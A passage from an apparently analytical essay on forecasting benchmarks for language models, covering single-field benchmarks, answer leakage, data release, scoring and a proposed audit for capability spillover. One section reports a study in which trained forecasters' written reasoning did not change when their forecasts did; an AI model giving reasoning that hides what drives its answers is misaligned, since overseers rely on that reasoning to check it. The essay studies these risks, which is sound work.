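The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of an agent's predictions that were right with the share of actual events that it predicted. An agent that reasoned step by step without tools scored 10.5. With news alone it scored 5.4, with event records alone 26.9, and with both 29.6. Nearly all the improvement came from looking up records of what the two countries had recently done, which is the kind of local knowledge that a narrow benchmark should reward. General skill also mattered. When agents could write their own programs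 to search the data, only GPT-4o benefited, because the other models weren't good enough at programming. The team didn't train any models, so we can't tell from the study whether practice on such questions carries over.

Other studies use ACLED, a database of political violence and protests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 predicted monthly deaths with and without recent news summaries and death counts. The extra information reduced its average error from 218 to 94 deaths in Israel but increased it from 326 to 363 in Somalia. This team didn't train its models either.

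A much narrower model did better in a later test. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) covered 22 countries and defined escalation as deaths rising above 130% of their recent level within 30 days. This happened in 132 of 660 test cases. Always predicting escalation would catch every case but be right only 20% of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.333 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o also scored 0.333, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.374. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, scored 0.402 using 11 features of recent violence and no country names. The published figures imply that it caught about 78 of the escalations and raised about 178 false alarms.

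The comparison gave the regression an advantage, because Nemkova had fitted it to 968 earlier cases, while the language models were old and received only the country's name and the dates. But when the language models also received three months of event counts, their scores fell to 0.168 for GPT-4o and 0.252 for Llama. The regression is also about as safe from spillover as a forecaster can be, since it consists of a few weights and can't learn to do anything else.

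### Combining a narrow model with a general one

A builder doesn't have to choose between a narrow model and a general one. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, found that a language model can improve an existing forecast even when the language model is less accurate. They adjust the existing forecast part of the way towards the language model's:

combined forecast = existing forecast + λ × (language model's forecast − existing forecast)

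Suppose the existing forecast is always 70%, while the true chance is 80% for half of the events and 60% for the other half. A language model gives 70% for the first half and 40% for the second. The avoidable part of its Brier score averages 0.025, compared with 0.01 for the existing forecast. But where the model's forecasts differ from the existing one, they differ in the right direction. With λ set to one third, the combined forecasts are 70% and 60%, and the avoidable part falls to 0.005.

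Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions, using existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models, some of them fitted to ACLED data. The best language model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the recalibrated existing forecasts. Combining the language models' forecasts with the existing ones still improved on the recalibrated forecasts by 3.35%. The language models helped more on questions where few people had traded or made forecasts. They helped about half as much if they were given the existing forecast first, presumably because they copied part of it.

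The improvement was small, and the four models were fairly weak and had no search tools. Still, a conflict-forecasting team could build a statistical model and then add a general model's forecasts, without ever training the general model.

### Epidemics and clinical events

Epidemics may also suit narrow models. In the simulated outbreaks of ForecastBench-Sim, textbook equations beat most general models when there was no vaccine. Those tests involved no training, so they don't show whether training a model to forecast epidemics would improve its other abilities.

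In May 2026, Lightning Rod, a company that trains forecasters for particular fields, announced that it had trained GPT-OSS-120B to predict clinical events from the notes in MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Ben Turtel, who led two of the earlier studies of outcome-based training, runs the company. The model learned from what appeared later in each patient's record. Training reduced its calibration error by about 70%, and the trained model slightly beat GPT-5 on the Brier score. The announcement includes no results outside medicine.

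The company has also used much the same method to train models that predict supply chain disruptions and the risks facing public companies. In September 2026 it announced $1.6 million in grants from Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, partly for a platform that turns messy data into training environments. A platform that can produce a forecaster for any field is a general tool, even if a hospital's forecaster is narrow.

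### Share prices

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, describe the single-field training experiment in more detail. They trained two models on 3,807 forecasting tasks set in the past, covering companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For each task, the model could look up prices, indicators and news from before a certain date, then had to predict the share's return over one to 126 trading days. The models first learned from worked examples and then from rewards based on actual returns.

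A forecast in the wrong direction scored zero. For one in the right direction, the score was

100 × 2 × smaller move / (predicted move + actual move)

so predicting a 3% rise before a 5% rise scored 75. On 396 later test questions, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 24.0 to 47.0 and the 30-billion-parameter model's from 27.4 to 54.7. The best general model, GLM-5.3, scored 52.4.

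These scores overstate the models' performance, because the team kept only questions on which the available evidence pointed towards what later happened. On all 412 candidate questions from the last test period, the larger model scored 35.17 and the smaller one 25.91. A simple rule that follows recent trends scored 28.33, beating the smaller model and all three leading general models.

Much of what the models learned was probably how far share prices usually move, which is of little use outside finance. About 80% of each model's gain came from better estimates of the size of price moves, rather than their direction. The smaller model's typical prediction was only 14% as large as the actual move before training, and 79% as large afterwards.

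But the smaller model also learned to do more research. Its typical number of tool calls rose from 4 to 17, and it looked at more news and market-wide data. The untrained model's score rose from 23.1 to 31.2 when it was given the evidence that the trained model had found. The trained model scored 44.6 on the same evidence, so it had also become better at interpreting what it read. Guo and colleagues don't report testing whether these skills help only with shares or would also help with other tasks, such as investigating a legal dispute.

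The training method is more likely to spread to other fields. After learning from the worked examples, the smaller model did so much research that 36% of its attempts no longer fitted in its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. The team let the model choose which parts of its work to replace with a summary, and adapted reinforcement learning to account for what was in the context window at each step. With both changes it scored 47.0, compared with 42.1 without the summaries. Any agent that works on long tasks can fill its context window, so the method could help agents in general, even though it was developed for a benchmark that covers only share prices.

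### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Limiting a benchmark to one field would backfire if that field were AI research. A model that predicts which AI experiments will succeed can speed up AI progress even if it can't predict anything else.

Suppose a company has 100 ideas for improving its next model, of which 20 would work, and it has enough computing power to test only 20. If it picks at random, it will find about four good ones. A predictor that correctly classifies 80% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones would label 32 ideas as good, and 16 of those would work. If the company tests 20 of the 32, it will find about ten that work. That is two and a half times as many improvements from the same computing power, but an equally accurate predictor of ceasefires would not help the company choose which ideas to test.

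In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for predicting the results of AI research. Their stated aim was to accelerate that research. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, and removed the results. A system had to predict which idea had done better on most of the tests in the paper. Its answer counted only if it chose the same idea when the two were swapped in order.

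The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair would perform better, and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, the system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% before training. The researchers also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs about language processing, with five experts voting on each pair. The system got 29 right, and the experts' majority vote got 22. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

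A much smaller model can learn the skill too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.1% on a new set of language-processing ideas, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Unusually, the team also tested whether the training carried over to other areas. A version that reasoned before answering scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' questions, which also covered areas such as computer vision and robotics. On results from fields such as speech synthesis and chemistry, training raised its score from 12.6% to 49.1%. Choosing an idea at random and keeping that choice when the order was swapped would score 50%, so the model may mostly have learned to give the same answer in both orders.

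General models now have some of this skill without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict the effects of 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the effect correctly 82% of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the actual results (R² = 0.49). The team estimates that choosing the idea the model rates highest from many would, on average, achieve √0.49 = 70% of the gain from choosing the best one.

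Records of past experiments make the predictions better. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 predict how changes would affect small language models. Its rank correlation with the actual results averaged 0.63, and rose to 0.73 when it could read about experiments on other small models. The team then let an AI agent choose 24 experiments to run. The best improvement it found was 11.6% larger with records from other models than without them.

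Another team with several of the same members, also based largely at Amazon, has used such a predictor to train a model to do AI research. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to reward a model for proposing changes that improve other models. Testing every proposal could have required 25,600 training runs at about 45 GPU-hours each, or more than a million GPU-hours and $16 million. Instead, they based the reward on a language model's prediction of each proposal's result. From time to time, they ran the proposals with the best predictions and gave the predictor the results. Without these corrections, its rankings eventually became worse than random.

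The trained model had only 27 billion parameters, but its proposals for standard language models improved them more than twice as much, on average, as GPT-6 Sol's proposals did. Before training, its proposals made the models worse on average. In this case, better forecasts led directly to better AI research, at least on small models.

Forecasting skill doesn't guarantee good choices in more open-ended research. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six leading models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, predicted the results and ranked the proposals. Their forecasts were better than a base rate, but there was no clear evidence that the experiment a model ranked highest was better than the one it had written down first.

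Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result needn't spend computing power running it. They compared models' predictions with the simple guess that an experiment will score the same as the one before it. The best models had closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. A popular benchmark would encourage developers to close the rest.

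Restricting the questions to safety experiments probably wouldn't remove the dual-use risk. A model that can predict which training method makes an AI system more honest may also be able to predict which one makes it better at programming, since this skill has already carried over between areas of AI research. Broad questions about AI carry less risk. A forecast of when AI will be able to do a certain job could help a government prepare, but it wouldn't help a company choose which experiment to run.

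### Objections to single-field benchmarks

General models often do well on narrow benchmarks. GLM-5.3 nearly matched the best specialist on the selected share-price questions, and GPT-5 was close behind the clinical forecaster. A company could therefore move up a narrow leaderboard by building a more capable general model, but it would have little reason to do so for a leaderboard about clashes in South Sudan. If a benchmark is open only to statistical models, general models can't compete, but users can still combine the winner's forecasts with a general model's.

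Single-field benchmarks may also be less useful to people making decisions. A government considering sanctions has to think about war, trade and domestic politics together. The forecasts Finnveden most wants, about how advanced AI will develop, don't belong to any field with a long record of similar events. A single-field benchmark gives up much of the benefit of better forecasting on such questions. It suits organisations with narrower jobs, such as an aid agency deciding where to send food.

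For such an agency, a narrow test can be more informative than a broad one. Nemkova found 0.29 English-language news articles per violent or protest event in Myanmar and 63.9 in Israel. In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, so its forecasts could not help the agency decide which of them needs help first. An average score over questions from many fields could easily hide this failure.

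Forecasting can also be dangerous in fields that serve the public. An army could use conflict forecasts to time an attack, and a government could use forecasts of protests to suppress them. Someone planning to release a disease could use an epidemic model to estimate the damage. Lightning Rod offers its technology to hospitals and is also an approved supplier to the US military. Builders can limit access to a finished system, but they can't easily control who uses a method they have published.

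### Choosing a field

A benchmark's builder should first rule out fields where better forecasts would directly help AI development. This excludes AI experiments and probably chip design. Fields that AI companies would enter for profit are also a poor choice, because the companies might train their general models on the questions.

The best of the remaining fields are those where a narrow model is already useful, so people can make progress with better data instead of a more capable general model. The events also have to be common enough to measure that progress. In the four countries with the heaviest news coverage in Nemkova's study, violence escalated in only five of 120 cases, too few to evaluate any forecaster well. Someone should also be ready to act on the forecasts, and the likely misuse should be minor or easy to prevent by limiting access.

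By these criteria, the fields compare roughly as follows:

| Field | Direct help to AI development | Evidence that narrow models work | Likely users | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | None | A simple regression beat two older language models | Aid agencies, diplomats | Planning attacks, suppressing protests |
| Epidemics | None | Textbook equations beat most general models in simulations | Health agencies | Planning a deliberate release |
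| Clinical events | None | A specialised language model slightly beat GPT-5 | Hospitals | Denying people insurance |
| Share prices | Little, but profits attract AI companies | A trend rule beat three leading general models | Investors | An advantage for whoever has the best system |
| AI experiments | Large | A small language model beat GPT-5 | AI companies | Faster AI development |

Conflict and epidemics look like the best fields for limiting spillover into general AI, because simple statistical models can make useful forecasts in both. Seasonal disease is probably the safer place to start. Outbreaks come every year, health agencies can act on the forecasts, and a model of winter flu is of little use to someone planning an attack.

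## Questions, data release and reporting that limit spillover

After choosing a field, benchmark builders still have to decide where the questions come from, what to publish and how to score the forecasts. These decisions affect how easily developers can use the benchmark to train general models, but builders usually make them with other aims in mind, such as keeping answers from leaking and getting results quickly.

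The questions can be about events that haven't happened yet, past events or simulated worlds:

| Questions | Wait for scores | Risk of leakage | Supply of training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, about the next day | A day | Very low | Hundreds of questions a day |
| Live, about the coming months | Months | Very low | Little until the questions resolve |
| Past | None | High without careful safeguards | As much as news archives can supply |
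| Simulated | None | Low if the worlds are new | Practically unlimited |

### Live questions

Nobody can train a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions until the questions resolve. ForecastBench regularly releases its questions, their resolutions, and forecasts by people and models with the reasons they gave, according to conference slides by the benchmark's team (ForecastBench, 2025). In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the questions released between March 2025 and February 2026.

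Live questions can also supply training data directly. In FutureWorld, Han and colleagues generated an average of 2,047 questions a day and kept 500, with outcomes due the next day. At 500 a day, FutureWorld would match OpenForecaster's 52,183 training questions in about 15 weeks.

Benchmark builders can slow such training by asking about events several months away, because each round has to wait for the outcomes. This also delays the scores for everyone else. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes 1,499 questions that software wrote and then resolved several months later. By then, developers may have replaced the models that made the forecasts. Scores from different periods are also hard to compare because the questions differ.

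Keeping resolved questions private for a year or two would probably do more to limit spillover. By then, most new models will have trained on text that reveals the outcomes, so training them to forecast those questions would help less. Until the questions are released, outsiders could check the scores only if the benchmark's builder showed them the questions in confidence.

### Past questions

Researchers can ask every model the same resolved questions and score the forecasts immediately. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers leak.

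Sometimes a question's inclusion in a test reveals its answer. If a forecast of whether humanity will discover aliens by 2040 is graded in 2035, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions used to test the Berkeley forecasting system had resolved early in this way. In another benchmark, the share was at least 10%. Benchmark builders can avoid this problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been settled by the time of the test.

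Software that writes questions from news reports can give the answer away by including details nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street.

Search engines leak much more. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 41% of them, at least one page that passed the filter directly revealed the answer. Pages with serious leaks improved a model's Brier score from 0.24 to 0.10. The ranking of results can also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

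The surest remedy is to save the evidence while the questions are still open. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded every two days what four commercial search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions. After the questions settled, they repeated some of the searches for a sample of 60, using each service's date filter where it had a suitable one. With the worst filter, the results effectively stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. A Gemini model scored 0.080 with those results and 0.224 with the recorded ones.

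Recording has to start before anyone knows the outcomes, so it can't help with older events. For those, builders can screen web pages or use an archive. *FutureSim* gives agents 7.36 million saved news articles and no web access. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines an archive with web pages that a language model has checked for later information. The model is given neither the question nor its answer, so it can't favour pages that point to the right outcome. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A second, more careful check of 3,087 pages found 14 that had wrongly passed the first.

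A low leakage rate can still affect many forecasts. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, found leaks in only 1.37% of search results after filtering, but their forecasters can see up to 20 results per question. If leaks were spread evenly, a forecaster that saw all 20 would see at least one leak about 24% of the time. Some researchers therefore try to measure the effect of the leaks that remain. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) estimates how much a model's knowledge of past outcomes has raised its score and subtracts that amount. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's written reasons into claims and checks when each one could first have been known.

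These safeguards can also increase the risk of spillover, because a fairer test is better training material. OpenForecaster's training questions, for example, were of little use until its developers removed the leaked answers. Wang and colleagues' software can write and resolve new questions for any past date in its archive, and the team has released the code, the data and the archive. Deciding what to release therefore matters more when leakage is well controlled.

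Past questions have one weakness as training material that filtering can't remove. A model that has learned who won an election has also learned something about who won the earlier primaries. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then practises only short-range forecasting.

### Supplying the evidence

If a benchmark gives every forecaster the same articles, developers can't raise their scores by building better search tools. This prevents one kind of spillover, although models could still get better at interpreting what they read.

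Fixing the evidence means the benchmark no longer tests research, which may matter more than anything else. Tao and colleagues used an AI judge that knew the outcomes to examine cases in which models did much worse than the market. The judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had missed as to information they had misread. Changing the search service moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models in the comparison differed by only 0.027. A benchmark with fixed evidence is a good test of judgement, but it may be a poor guide to which complete system forecasts best.

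### Simulated worlds

Benchmark builders can generate simulated worlds whenever they need new questions. ForecastBench-Sim (Lee et al.) draws 100 yes-or-no questions from each saved city, and one processor core can replay the city 1,000 times in under two minutes.

A model could also learn more from each of these questions than from a real one. Real outcomes are so noisy that a developer may need hundreds of questions to tell a good forecast from a slightly worse one. With 1,000 replays, the developer knows an event's true probability to within about three percentage points, so one question is nearly always enough to tell the two apart.

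Lee and colleagues suggest using simulated worlds for reinforcement learning, and they have published their code and data. They haven't tested whether skills learned this way would carry over to real events, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* also calls this uncertain. But models make at least one mistake in both settings, underestimating how high a number might go. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile 25% of the time, but they did so 56% of the time in the strategy game at 150 turns ahead and 82% of the time in old US measles records at 20 weeks ahead. Training that corrected this in the game might also correct it for measles, which would improve calibration, the less worrying kind of gain.

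Simulated questions therefore have an uncertain effect on spillover. Most knowledge of how a game works is useless elsewhere, but simulators can supply unlimited questions with unusually clear feedback. Keeping the simulated worlds private protects the test but does little to prevent training on similar ones, because the simulators that Lee and colleagues used are open source.

### What to release

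Researchers can publish a benchmark's scores without giving developers anything to train on. They could also release training material, such as the benchmark's questions and answers, examples of good research and reasoning, or an environment in which agents can practise.

Other teams train models on the data that benchmark builders and forecasting researchers release. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied forecasters trained on OpenForecaster's public questions. They removed influential news articles from the model's prompt and checked whether its written reasoning changed along with its forecast. In 23% of the cases with a large effect, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. Withholding data could hinder safety research like this, which matters to people who rely on a model's reasoning to check its forecasts.

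FutureSearch has publicly released only part of its benchmark BTF-2. Anyone can download the 1,417 questions with their answers, the forecasts and reasoning of FutureSearch's best agent, and research notes averaging about 12,000 characters per question, but researchers have to ask for access to the frozen search system. The announcement doesn't mention spillover. Restricting access makes it harder for developers to have a model practise searching in the same environment, but they can still train it to imitate the research notes, which total about 17 million characters.

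To limit spillover, a builder should usually think hardest about reasoning traces (records of how an agent researched and answered a question) and search environments. Developers can train models on both, as Ye and colleagues did with Forecast-Dojo. Questions matter less because they are cheap to replace. OpenForecaster's question set cost only $2,200, so withholding a similar one would hardly slow a large company. Recorded search results are harder to replace because nobody can record them again.

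Withholding questions and data also makes a benchmark harder to trust. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for questions that software resolved using web search, and outsiders can't find such errors in questions they can't see. Researchers also lose a way to test new ideas. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that Prophet Arena had released no historical data, so new systems couldn't be tested on its past questions. These problems mostly affect universities and small companies, because large AI companies can build their own benchmarks.

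A reasonable compromise is for the benchmark's builder to publish the scores, the method for resolving questions and a random sample of resolved questions. The builder could then run outside systems on the remaining questions and give researchers access to the environment if they agree not to use it for training. There is no direct evidence of how much spillover this would prevent. This approach would work best for material that companies can't cheaply recreate.

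### What to reward

A benchmark that scores only calibration can give a perfect score to a forecaster who knows almost nothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika's preference for calibration over accuracy suggests such a benchmark. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives five favourites 10% each and the rest 0.5% each, and one of the favourites is elected. The second forecaster is more useful and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099), but her calibration is worse because one of the five cardinals she gave 10% was elected, a rate of 20%.

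A builder could instead set a minimum level of accuracy, roughly what general models already achieve, and use calibration to rank the systems that reach it. Developers would then have little reason to train for more accuracy. Users couldn't learn from the ranking which system is most accurate, though, and many will want to know.

Consistency is another possible target. For example, a forecaster shouldn't give a candidate a higher probability of winning by at least five points than by at least one. Builders can check this without waiting for the election. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir et al., 2025) found that consistency scores correlate strongly with later Brier scores.

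But consistency doesn't require knowledge either. A forecaster who knows nothing about three candidates can be perfectly consistent by giving each a one-in-three chance. Yuan and colleagues made the forecasts of a system based on GPT-5.1 fully consistent just by adjusting the probabilities, which improved its Brier score by only 2.8%.

Their own method worked much better. For each question, a language model wrote related questions, such as whether the opposite would happen, and the GPT-5.1 system forecast them all. A smaller model, which they trained on ForecastBench questions, then read all the forecasts and the reasons for them and revised each forecast. Measures of inconsistency fell by 82 to 90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasons, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

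Most of the gain in accuracy therefore depended on comparing reasons. That skill might well be useful outside forecasting, though Yuan and colleagues report results only for forecasts. Rewarding consistency limits spillover if developers make forecasts consistent by adjusting the numbers, but perhaps not if they train models to reason more coherently.

A more direct approach is to score only the performance that general capability doesn't predict. The builder would fit a line relating many models' forecasting scores to their ECIs, then rank each model by how far it beats the line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line predicts a Brier score of 0.16 at an ECI of 140 and 0.14 at an ECI of 150. A model with an ECI of 140 and a Brier score of 0.15 beats the line by 0.01. If its developer makes it more capable in general, raising its ECI to 150 and improving its Brier score to 0.13, it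 still beats the line by 0.01, so the developer gains nothing in the ranking.

Such a ranking would be hard to use. A model with an ECI of 150 and a Brier score of 0.138 forecasts better than the one that scored 0.15, but would rank below it. The ranking would also be noisy, because capability explains most of the differences between models in ForecastBench-Sim and much of what remains may be luck. For now, builders could publish this score beside the ordinary one, but they shouldn't rank models by it alone.

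Paleka and colleagues recommend instead showing the system the market price and scoring how much its forecast improves on that price. Copying the price then earns no credit, so the score is a better test of skill. This method probably wouldn't reduce spillover, because beating a market takes better research or judgement than its traders have.

### A spillover audit

Choosing questions and scores carefully doesn't show whether a benchmark's material makes models more capable in general. A builder has to test that. The test that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend has no control group and sets no limit on how large the gain in general ability may be. A fuller audit of a benchmark's training material would have five steps:

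1. Choose the tests and publish the limits before training anything. The general tests should be broad, and the forecasting questions should resolve after the training ends.
2. Run all the tests on the starting model.
3. Train one copy on the forecasting material and a control copy on something companies already use, such as mathematics and coding problems. Give both the same amount of computing power, and repeat each kind of training several times.
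4. Run the tests again, and subtract the control copy's gains from the forecasting copy's.
5. Publish the changes in forecasting and in general ability, with confidence intervals.

Suppose a builder decides that forecasting training must improve the Brier score by at least 0.01 more than the control does. The builder also wants to be confident that the extra gain on general tests is below 1.5 percentage points, so the top of its 95% confidence interval has to be below that. These are invented results for two sets of training questions:

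| | Starting model | Control | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.205 | 0.180 | 0.170 |
| Average on general tests | 62.0% | 62.5% | 62.4% | 65.1% |
| Forecasting gain over control | | | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| General gain over control, in points | | | −0.1 (−1.1 to 0.9) | 2.6 (1.6 to 3.6) |
| Result | | | Passes | Fails |

Set B produces the better forecaster, but its extra 0.01 improvement in Brier score comes with a 2.7-point gain in general ability. The builder could release Set A and withhold Set B, or find and remove the part of Set B that caused the general gain.

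A set with a general gain of 0.9 points and an interval from −0.1 to 1.9 would not pass either. If it did, builders could pass by running tests too small to detect a gain. Intervals as narrow as those in the table can require about 18,000 general test questions, and differences between training runs would widen the intervals.

An average can also hide opposite changes in different skills, so builders should set a separate limit for each important skill. The limits should be strictest for skills that would speed up AI research, such as programming.

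Subtracting the control's gains can also hide spillover. A forecasting set that raises general scores can pass because the control, mathematics practice, raises them more, even though a company could use both. Auditors should therefore publish the change from the starting model as well.

Publishing a failed audit could encourage the effect the audit was meant to prevent, because companies that want more capable models would learn that a certain kind of forecasting practice improves them. The builder should decide beforehand what to publish if the audit fails, for example the size of the gain but not the training material.

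The audit covers only skills that a model learns in training. Researchers could check a scaffold by giving it and an ordinary research agent the same base model and budget, then comparing them on tasks such as reviewing medical studies. The effect of developers treating a benchmark as a target is harder to test, but benchmark builders could at least require entrants to disclose whether they trained on forecasting questions.

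### Which measures builders already take

Several of these measures are already in use, mostly for reasons unrelated to spillover:

| Measure | Example | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Live questions | ForecastBench, FutureX, Prophet Arena | Preventing leakage |
| Saved evidence | ForecastGym, FutureSim | Preventing leakage, repeating tests |
| Search environment only on request | BTF-2 | Not stated |
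| Separate calibration score | Wang and colleagues' benchmark | Showing whether users can rely on the probabilities |
| Consistency score | *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* | Scoring forecasts without waiting |
| Comparison with general capability | ForecastBench-Sim | Checking that the benchmark measures real skill |
| General tests before and after training | OpenForecaster | Seeing whether gains carry over |
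| Control copy with equal training | None known | |
| Limit on spillover set in advance | None known | |
| Ranking by performance beyond general capability | None known | |

OpenForecaster's developers came closest to an audit. One control run would have added only about 5% to the computing time they used.
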